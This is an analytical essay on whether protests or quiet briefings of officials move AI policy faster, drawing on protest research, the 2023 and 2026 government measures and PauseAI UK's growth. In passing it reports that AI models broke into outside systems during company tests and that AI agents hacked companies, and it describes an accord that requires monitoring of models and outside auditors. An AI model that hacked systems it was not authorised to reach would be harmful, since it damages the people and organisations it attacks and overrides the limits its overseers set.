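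In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) added election results and the bills politicians proposed and passed. They again found minimal effects beyond online attention, except after Floyd's death, when support for Democrats and legislative activity on race both increased. They also found that protests generally don't provoke a political backlash unless they turn violent, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that a young AI movement would damage its own cause.

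These results may be too pessimistic for AI. Most Americans had firm views on guns and Donald Trump long before anyone marched, whereas many have thought little about limits on AI. If a pause is already as popular as PauseAI US believes, campaigners need attention more than persuasion. But attention that fades in two weeks is useful only if officials have something to decide before then. Opponents of SOPA held their blackout six days before a scheduled Senate vote, but campaigners marching for an AI treaty that nobody has drafted have no such date to aim for.

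### Votes by the next election

Protest's effect on elections is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. Several researchers have used rain to get around this problem. Rain keeps some people at home, and where it falls on a given day is close to random once researchers account for how often it usually rains in each town. If the protesters' side later does better in the towns that stayed dry, the larger protests there may be the reason.

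In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the United States. Rain roughly halved attendance. The researchers compared rainy and dry counties over the following year and a half.

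Counties where the rallies stayed dry had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers by July 2010. Their rallies on the next tax day were about twice as large as they would otherwise have been, and their residents gave more money to a Tea Party political fund. In the November 2010 congressional elections, each additional 0.1% of the population that had protested raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points. The Harvard Crimson (2013) reported that the protests brought Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes in total, or about seven for every protester.

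Those votes came nineteen months after the first national rallies. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by creating local organisations. Many founders of Tea Party groups had met at a protest, and after the first rallies the groups put more effort into raising money and holding regular meetings. The rallies therefore helped build standing capacity, meaning trained organisers and local groups that are ready before anyone needs them.

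A protest can influence votes much faster when an election is close. In April 2002 the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round of France's presidential election. On 1 May, four days before that vote, about one and a half million people marched against him. *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?* (Lagios, Méon and Tojerow, 2022) again used rainfall, and estimated that Le Pen would have done 0.9 to 2.8 points better without the marches. There was no time to build local groups, so the effect must have come another way. Respondents in towns with bigger protests were less willing to admit having voted for Le Pen in the first round, which suggests that large marches made people ashamed to support him. The published version, *Media, Spillovers and Social Norms* (Lagios, Méon and Tojerow, 2025), also concluded that the effect spread beyond the towns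 that held marches.

The French protesters asked people only to vote against Le Pen that Sunday, and Jacques Chirac would have beaten him easily anyway. AI campaigners could hope for a similar result only if an election offered a clear choice between a candidate who supported limits on AI and one who did not.

Some effects of protest appear much later. Hungerman and Moorthy found in 2023 that rain on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, predicted environmental attitudes in surveys from 1977 to 1993. The effect was strongest among people under 20 in 1970. Effects that depend on young people growing up would come too late for a movement with a deadline in 2030.

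### Doubts about the rainfall studies

The effects in these studies are large, and critics have asked whether protest caused them. In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), Michael Dickens reviewed five natural experiments, in which the variation comes from chance events such as rain rather than from an experimenter. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and hoped to find that protests work, but he dropped one of the favourable studies because it failed a basic test.

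The rejected study, Klein Teeselink and Melios's *Weather to protest*, reported that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests raised the Democratic vote in the counties where they took place. If rain changed votes by keeping protesters at home, rain on days without protests should have had no effect. But rain in the two weeks from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, predicted the vote almost as well as rain during the protests. *Weather to protest* suggests that this is because a wet spring in a county often continues into a wet June. Dickens was not convinced by this explanation.

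The Tea Party study did much better on the same test. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis for hundreds of other April days, and almost none produced an effect as large as the rally day did. Dickens still worried that, because neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, thousands of counties provide much less evidence than thousands of independent observations would.

Journals may also publish positive results more readily than null ones. To test how much this could matter, Dickens combined the Tea Party study with one on the 2017 Women's March and, for each real study, added an imaginary one that found no effect. The estimated effect per protester fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. Dickens still gave a 90% probability that protest works in some contexts, but noted that all the protests in the five studies were large, nationwide and American.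 Their demands were also fairly mainstream.

*Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) questions a more basic assumption of the method, that rain affects votes only by changing the size of the protest. Mellon searched the literature for other things that weather influences and listed 194 possible ways that assumption could fail. In many published studies, a side effect of plausible size would overturn the result. Lagios and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism by allowing rain to have some direct effect on the vote, and their main result held. Rain also had only four days to affect the vote in other ways in their case, compared with nineteen months in the Tea Party's.

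The rainfall studies are hard to reconcile with Gethin and Pons, who found almost no effect on elections. Protests may bring supporters to the polls without changing many minds. This would fit the results in the Tea Party counties, where Republicans gained votes as a share of the population while Democrats did not lose any. The Tea Party may also have been unusual because its rallies left so many local groups behind. Most of the rainfall studies are of exceptional movements, so the average protest probably has less effect than those studies suggest.

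### Campaigns to bring down governments

Campaigners often cite different data, from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average, and the violent ones nine.

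Three years would be fast enough for many AI timelines, but the figure leaves out the slowest stage, which is recruiting the first supporters. The data include only campaigns in which at least 1,000 people took part, and generally count their length from the start of mass action. Groups that spent ten years trying to attract their first thousand supporters appear late or not at all. The average also includes campaigns that failed quickly, so it measures how long campaigns last rather than how long they take to win.

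Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This became known as the "3.5% rule", and in the United States 3.5% is about 12 million people. Chenoweth has since warned against treating it as a law. Few campaigns became that large, and many won with fewer people. At least two campaigns, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, passed the threshold and still failed. A campaign that can bring out so many people has probably also won the sympathy of many others, and that wider support may matter more than the number who take part.

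The rule also concerns a different kind of goal, removing a ruler. A dictator can fall within days if soldiers refuse to fire and civil servants stop work. A law on AI needs legislators to write it, vote for it and fund inspectors, and a president can ignore a march about AI without losing office. Elected governments can also offer a small concession and wait for the crowd to go home. A campaign against a ruler has what it asked for once the ruler flees, but a limit on AI has to stay in force for years.

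Gethin and Pons cite 2023 work by Chenoweth suggesting that, even against governments, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to its lowest level in more than a century, although protests had become larger and more frequent. One explanation is that the internet has made it too easy to gather a crowd.

### When the crowd comes first

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci developed this explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent about six months arranging buses, food, toilets and a sound system for a quarter of a million people, without email or a cheap way to reach them. They could do it because the civil rights movement had spent years building organisations and learning to work together. A politician watching the crowd could reasonably infer that the same people could register voters or run a boycott.

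The Women's March of 2017 grew from a few Facebook posts to millions of marchers in a little over ten weeks. It was many times larger than the 1963 march, but its size was much weaker evidence of what its organisers could do next. Tufekci thinks people should see such marches as a movement's first step, whereas the 1963 march came after years of work.

Her second point is that people who spend months planning a march also learn how to settle disputes and choose someone to speak for them. A crowd that forms online has not had that practice. When its first tactic stops working, it has no accepted way to choose another, and nobody has the authority to negotiate if the government makes an offer. A movement that asks for an AI pause would need to negotiate details such as which models the pause covers.

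Research on France's Yellow Vests, who began protesting against a fuel tax in 2018, gives this argument some support. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* that online organising first helped produce large, peaceful protests, which then set off a more radical wave of activity online. About half of the movement's later radicalisation online happened because moderates left after seeing radical content. An AI coalition that ranges from nurses to people who fear human extinction could lose its moderates in the same way.

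A movement can build its organization after people turn out to protest, as the Tea Party did. Many of its local leaders were strangers until they met at a rally, and they built groups that lasted at least until the next election. On this evidence, the number of people still meeting six months after they attended an Irreplaceable rally may be a better measure of the movement's strength than its 50 rallies in ten weeks.

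### From protest to policy

There is less research on how protest affects policy than on how it affects attention and votes. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* describes the effects on policy as mixed and highly dependent on context, including political structures and public opinion. Scholars disagree about how protest and public opinion combine. In one model described by Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), protest amplifies the influence public opinion already has on legislators. In another, a movement changes policy only when public opinion and protest push together. Under either model, protest for an AI pause would be more likely to succeed if most voters already support a pause, but researchers have tested both models in only a few countries and on a few issues.

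The Tea Party again provides the best evidence that protest can influence legislators quickly. Members of the House whose districts had large rallies then voted more conservatively, and the change lasted at least until the next election. But most of them were voting on bills Democrats had proposed, so the movement was mainly asking them to vote no.

In contrast to Gethin and Pons, *Protest and State Policy Agendas* reports a link between marches and new gun laws after the Parkland shooting. It follows gun bills in all 50 states each month from 2017 to 2019 and finds that gun-control bills were more likely to advance and pass where people had marched for them. The marches did not seem to discourage laws that loosened controls. People may have marched more in states where legislators were already willing to act. Florida passed its law fastest, two weeks before the main national march.

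*Protest Matters* (Archibong, Okafor and colleagues, 2026) uses Nigerian public finance records from 1988 to 2016 to study whether protesting regions received more government money. They did, but only if they were politically aligned with the government that paid it out. Protesters in unaligned regions faced more police violence. If American politics works at all similarly, an AI movement would get faster results from officials who already sympathize with it than from those it most needs to persuade.

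*Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that police reform after 2020 advanced where local organisations kept lobbying between protests and stalled where people turned out only occasionally. It puts participation in that year's Black Lives Matter protests at 26 million. That is well above 3.5% of the population, though spread over weeks, and Congress still did not pass the main police reform bill. Some states passed nearly 80% of proposed police accountability bills, while others passed less than 2%.

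That matches the Tea Party study and Tufekci's argument, but the comparison between states is weak evidence of cause. Brookings also acknowledges that party control of a state's legislature matters enormously. States with strong local organisations often have sympathetic legislators too, and the commentary does not separate the effects of the two.

Brookings adds that cities often adopted reforms and then failed to carry them out. An AI campaign that disbanded once its law passed would run the same risk, because AI companies would still have lobbyists when the inspectors' budget came up for renewal.

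## How fast elite persuasion works and how long its results last

A march can put an issue in the news within days, but people who prefer briefing officials say briefings can change policy within months. That seemed to happen in 2023, when governments that had shown little interest in catastrophic risks from AI took them up within about half a year. The United States also began to require reports from companies building the most powerful models, but a new president cancelled the requirement less than fifteen months later.

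### Seven months in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. No company paused. A week after the letter, the British government published its plans for AI, which included no new law.

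British policy then changed quickly. In April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which all three had signed, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

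In July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. On 30 October President Joe Biden went further, signing an executive order that required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. No known model had used that many operations at the time.

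The summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Sunak launched an AI Safety Institute to test them. Transformer credits the institute with recruiting leading technical staff from AI companies and prompting other countries to set up similar bodies.

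Biden's order came 222 days after the open letter. The letter had asked for a pause, but governments instead produced reporting rules, a declaration and a testing body.

### What ChatGPT contributed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Officials could try it themselves, and many would have wanted to do something about AI even without a letter.

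An earlier appeal suggests what persuasion could do without ChatGPT. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, about research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk signed that one too, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter helped attract money for research, but no government responded with rules. The comparison is rough, because the 2015 letter was not a call for regulation.

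ChatGPT's release explains why governments acted on AI in 2023 better than it explains the policies they chose. Most people who used ChatGPT worried about cheating, false information or their jobs. Few would have thought of a reporting rule based on computing power, or an institute to check whether models could help someone build a biological weapon. Specialists had been working on such ideas for years and had them ready when officials started asking.

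Chance also played a part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

### The years behind the briefings

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the danger from AI. By then, few politicians had shown any interest in the subject.

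Placing people near government took even longer. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later worked in Biden's White House and then became head of the RAND Corporation. Politico reported that RAND staff helped draft the 2023 order. Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

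The order came almost five years after the new think tank was founded, nine years after Bostrom's book and 23 years after the founding of Yudkowsky's institute. An advocate starting in December 2026 does not have to repeat the work done in those years, but many of the officials whom specialists had come to know left government with Biden.

New relationships with officials take time to build. Segerie of CeSIA says he used to arrive with urgent talking points, which he calls "the bazooka". He now prefers to find out what an official is working on that month and help with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may ask about something closer to Segerie's real concern, and by then will trust the answer. In a French ministry only two or three people may matter, and they know each other, so one bad meeting can end access to all of them.

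### Einstein's letter and the bomb project

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October. A government committee on uranium met on 21 October, less than twelve weeks after Einstein signed the letter.

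The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000. In the summer of 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Washington, where the committee's chairman put them in his safe without showing his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to the United States in August, and went round the country urging American scientists to act. Roosevelt approved a serious effort that October. The US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which ran the full-scale project, on 13 August 1942, three years and eleven days after Einstein signed his letter. By then the United States was at war, and many historians give the British findings more credit for the project than the letter.

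In 1939 Szilard had asked for something that a government facing a dangerous rival was inclined to want. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. He knew far more about the weapon by then, but officials held the petition back, and President Harry Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. People who brief officials about slowing AI are also asking for restraint, so their position is closer to Szilard's in 1945.

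### What experiments on politicians have found

Researchers can test persuasion more directly by choosing at random which politicians receive a message. In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition whose supporters emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces. Each received about three emails. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research, the emails made legislators 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Each legislator represented only about 3,000 people, so three emails may have been a lot.

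Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls in Michigan, where constituents called randomly chosen legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. Bergan (2015) puts the effect at 11 to 12 percent. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and more calls did not seem to increase the effect. Members of Congress hear from far more people, and *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one congressional vote would take about 2.2 million messages.

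In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, according to the study's abstract, which Washington Monthly reproduced.

All three experiments show the influence of a constituency, even a tiny one, so they are weak evidence that specialists can succeed without one. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested expertise on its own. They worked in a Southern state with a disabled veteran who lobbied for other veterans. He briefed 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in person about pending bills. Legislators on his list cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was meant to cover, compared with 16.3% where nobody gave a briefing,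 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. He happened to get more popular bills, which explains part of that gap, but he still raised support by about 4 percentage points after the researchers allowed for this. Legislators seem to have trusted information more when it came from someone who was not asking for anything.

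The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research summaries to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone tweeted, whether or not they had received the research, so these experiments could easily have missed a small effect. *Writing Your Representatives* adds that the lobbyists made contact only once or twice, while lobbyists say long relationships matter most. Yet all three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

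The most encouraging result for specialists comes from an experiment in Brazil that Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported in 2021. They invited randomly selected mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, the towns of mayors who learned about the research were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters. But this policy was easy to adopt, because a mayor can order the letters without asking anyone, they cost little, and no industry opposes them.

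A briefing about AI may work as the one in Brazil did if the official has never heard of the risk and can take a cheap step alone, such as asking a company for test results. The American results are a better guide for a limit on AI that would cost the industry billions. None of the experiments involved a measure that expensive or an opponent that well funded.

### What became of the 2023 measures

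Biden's administration announced in January 2024 that it had used its order to make leading developers report on their models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, but it never finished it. Technology groups had threatened to challenge the order in court, NOTUS reports, but Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The EU's AI Act has lasted better because undoing a law takes more than a signature. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different set of rules, on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would be serious for people harmed by those uses, but it would leave most of the rules on catastrophic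 risk in place. Segerie says those rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Company leaders can change their minds as quickly as presidents can. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

The testing institutes have survived. Britain's Labour government kept the one Sunak founded and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration renamed its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, which may be why nobody fought hard to close them. But they had staff and working relationships with the companies when the government next became worried.

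### What governments did in 2026

That happened in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the intelligence agencies. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety work, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

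Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days before release. Taking part would have been voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and hand China the lead.

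Accounts differ about who else intervened. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made similar calls. But according to The Jakarta Post (2026), Musk and Meta said the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided not to sign. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump was already inclined to agree with Sacks.

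Elite persuasion rarely works faster than this, and here it worked against restraining AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the voluntary scheme, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. But the victory was brief, because on 2 June Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to 30 days and kept the ban on licensing, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

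Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, the heads of five leading companies and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

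In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Congress has considered a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Transformer wrote in June that it was the best yet but might not advance far in Congress.

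Events explain the timing of these measures best. The June order, which dealt mostly with cybersecurity, came after a model that was good at hacking. The accord came after models had hacked real systems, and it asks companies to prevent this. Private conversations help explain why the measures were so mild, since the people with the easiest access to Trump mostly opposed anything stronger.

Voters' influence is harder to see in this record. Trump may have hoped to reassure voters when he signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, but he gave up very little by signing it. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help them control the pace of progress. Officials might be expected to listen to these experts, but have not given them a binding rule either.

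### Why insiders cannot say who deserves the credit

Segerie estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. A minister who adopts an idea from one seldom says where it came from, and several groups may have suggested it. When Segerie listed important results of quiet work on AI policy, he said he did not know who was responsible for many of them and that CeSIA had been absent from most of the meetings.

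A commenter who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused even the results for which it claimed partial credit. Segerie replied that he claimed credit for only a few results that outsiders could check, such as amendments to the questions companies answer about their safety practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. These included one he had helped add about protecting whistleblowers. Such changes are real but small, and many people or groups could have contributed to most of the larger results.

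The commenter also worried that nobody corrects bad advice if nobody sees it. A clumsy group could damage relations with a ministry for everyone else without anyone finding out. Success is also hard to judge. Segerie passes on Gabriel Alfour's argument that officials tend to adopt language they already find acceptable, so a group that counts how often officials use its wording may be measuring how far it has adapted to them.

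Funders therefore have little evidence for judging a specialist's claim that a briefing changed policy. A movement's claims are hard to check too, but outsiders can at least count the people at a march. For the advocate with $500,000, an amendment with a known date and a named sponsor is better evidence than a list of meetings.

### Agenda, decision and enforcement

| Measure | Time taken | Binding? | What happened next |
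|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 7 months from the open letter | Yes, for reporting | Trump rescinded it within 15 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 7 months from the open letter | No | Survived a change of government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | About 3 years from the Commission's proposal | Yes | Model rules apply; Commission proposed delaying others |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Weeks to months from Mythos | No, for companies | Followed by the voluntary accord |
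| White House accord, September 2026 | About 2 months from the first incident reports | No | First deadlines on 31 December |

Specialists can get governments to consider AI risk within months if a new model has just alarmed or impressed officials, as happened in 2023 and again in 2026. For most of the two decades before ChatGPT, similar arguments had little effect on governments. Even when officials are alarmed, they may respond to only some of the risks. Segerie says Mythos made officials more worried about hacking but not yet about biological weapons or loss of control.

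A decision can also come within months when one person has the power to make it. Legislatures are slower. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced an AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later, about twenty months after the first bill was introduced. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they may build. Most of these measures required little of the industry, so their speed is weaker evidence of how long a pause would take. Legislators such as Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI but wanted more public support, may wait longer before backing a pause.

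Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for persuasion. According to Segerie, the "Fable ban" blocked Anthropic from offering one model in Europe but not from building a better one. No government has yet enforced a limit on how capable a model companies may train. The EU can now fine developers who break its rules on models, and Segerie expects the result to depend on whether a commissioner is willing to fine them during a geopolitical crisis. He also concedes that access to ministers probably ends on election day, while legislatures and public pressure work more slowly but remain more effective under a hostile government.

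## How fast the AI movement has grown since 2023

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. On 21 November 2026, the group led about 1,000 people through central London to Downing Street. That is fast growth, but AI campaigners began with hardly any ability to put public pressure on governments, and 1,000 people is still a small crowd for a national demand.

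### Counting the London marches

London has the most useful record because, by Miller's account, it has hosted larger AI protests than any other city.

| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, at Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Up to early 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest so far | Under 50 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others, past AI company offices in King's Cross | About 300 |
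| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, from the BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, also from the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds |

For years, even the largest AI safety protests were small. The post *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever* announced protests for 21 October 2023 in seven places, including London, across six countries. More than a year later, no PauseAI UK protest had drawn as many as 50 people.

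Organisers of the February 2026 march gave very different counts. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with thousands. Miller tries to count the peak number of people present, which leaves out some people who arrive late or leave early. In February he could not see the whole crowd from any one spot, and he calls his figure of 300 highly uncertain.

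CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, the fullest account of the November march, reports close to 1,000 people, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gives about 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. Neither article states who counted the marchers, so the figure may come from the organisers.

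### The seven-month doubling

After the February march, Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance had doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter pointed out that a protest in February 2025 had been smaller than the trend implied, and that the 300 people a year later included Pull the Plug's supporters as well as PauseAI's. Miller accepted most of this and replied that he had only meant to show that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up, not that seven months should be taken seriously as a specific number.

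Miller said the protest in 2025 was small because he had been busy and had put much less work into it. He said attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising. The attendance figures therefore partly reflect how much time a few people had, and they could rise or fall without any change in how many Britons worry about AI.

In one of Miller's two hopeful scenarios, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause. A crowd of a thousand would have to double ten times to reach a million (1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000). At a rough doubling time of seven months, that would take 70 months, putting the march in about September 2032. To hold it by the end of 2029, PauseAI UK would have to double its crowd every 3.7 months, which is almost exactly as fast as METR finds AI's time horizons doubling.

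If attendance had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from 300 people in February to about 710 at the march on 21 November, but about 1,000 came. Whether growth at this faster rate could bring a million people before 2030 depends on which February count is right.

| February 2026 count | Doubling time up to November | A million people at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's half of 300) | 3.2 months | Mid-2029 |
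| 300 | 5.0 months | Early 2031 |
| 500 | 8.7 months | Early 2034 |

Miller thinks 150 is too low, because many marchers had come for both groups. But nobody can rule out any of these rows with much confidence, and they differ by more than four years. The growth rate depends too heavily on how someone counted a moving crowd in King's Cross to be a sound basis for an advocate's plan.

### Why the rate will probably change

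Growth could slow because the easiest recruits join first. London has hundreds of AI safety researchers, and some of the early protesters probably needed no persuading. A million marchers would be about one in 70 people in Britain, where most people have never been to a protest.

Miller's own model also predicts that the growth rate will change. He assumes that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and that better AI keeps supplying evidence. Suppose the evidence so far has convinced only people whose threshold is at least three standard deviations below average. Enough evidence to convince everyone at least two standard deviations below average would multiply the number of worried people by about 17. The next two steps of the same size would multiply it by about 7 and then about 3. Miller expects evidence to arrive faster as AI improves,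 which would offset some of this slowdown.

The movement could also grow much faster than any steady rate, and Miller is counting on that. In his scenario, a million people march after an AI catastrophe that is serious but leaves society intact. The commenter calculated that steady doubling would produce only about 10,000 marchers by February 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply that number by a hundred.

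The commenter then gave rough odds for the whole scenario: a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance that the right kind of catastrophe happens, and a 10% chance that the government responds as hoped, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, because a government is far more likely to respond after a catastrophe. He also put the chance of the catastrophe at about 30%, though he was very unsure. If the government then had an even chance of responding, the combined probability would be 7.5%. Both figures are guesses, and neither allows for the chance that a march of that size would happen without PauseAI, or that Britain would fail to bring the United States and China into a treaty.

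### The surge of September 2026

The movement has already surged once without a catastrophe to trigger it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newspapers were already reporting that AI agents had hacked companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller said the group had grown fairly steadily for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

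PauseAI had volunteers ready when Coxon resigned. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of them, Laiba Rehman, who had put her astrophysics studies on hold to work against AI risk. She had already handed out leaflets, run media campaigns and given public talks, and she then helped organise an emergency protest. On 15 September, a week after the resignation, campaigners demanded stronger safeguards outside Downing Street. The protest also got national coverage in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

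Far fewer people marched in November than had signed up in September. Even if "tens of thousands" means just 20,000 and every marcher had joined during the surge, at most one in 20 of the new supporters came. Some may live far from London. Still, Gethin and Pons found that online attention to American protests usually disappeared within two weeks, and PauseAI UK held its largest march more than ten weeks after the resignation.

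The surge also weakens the case for paying organisers to create public concern. Two employees of an AI company did more to grow PauseAI UK in a few days than its own organisers had in three years. This fits Miller's view that AI itself will prompt most people to join, and that PauseAI UK's job is to make use of people who are already worried.

### Volunteers and money

That job needs people who will work regularly. In the spring of 2026, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event or take an action when asked. In his other hopeful scenario, PauseAI UK lobbies the way the American sugar industry does, and every MP has 20 volunteers in their constituency who write to the office and attend meetings together. He puts the total at 10,000, but 20 volunteers in each of the 650 constituencies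 would be 13,000.

If the number of volunteers also doubled every seven months, the 100 occasional helpers would become 10,000 in just under four years, by early 2030. The 20 regulars would take more than five years. Miller gave a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before transformative AI with the funding and staff he had, and about 50% with ten staff. He counted anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests, a much lighter commitment than the original scenario's "highly dedicated" suggests. The surge in September may have improved these odds, if PauseAI UK found work for the newcomers before they lost interest.

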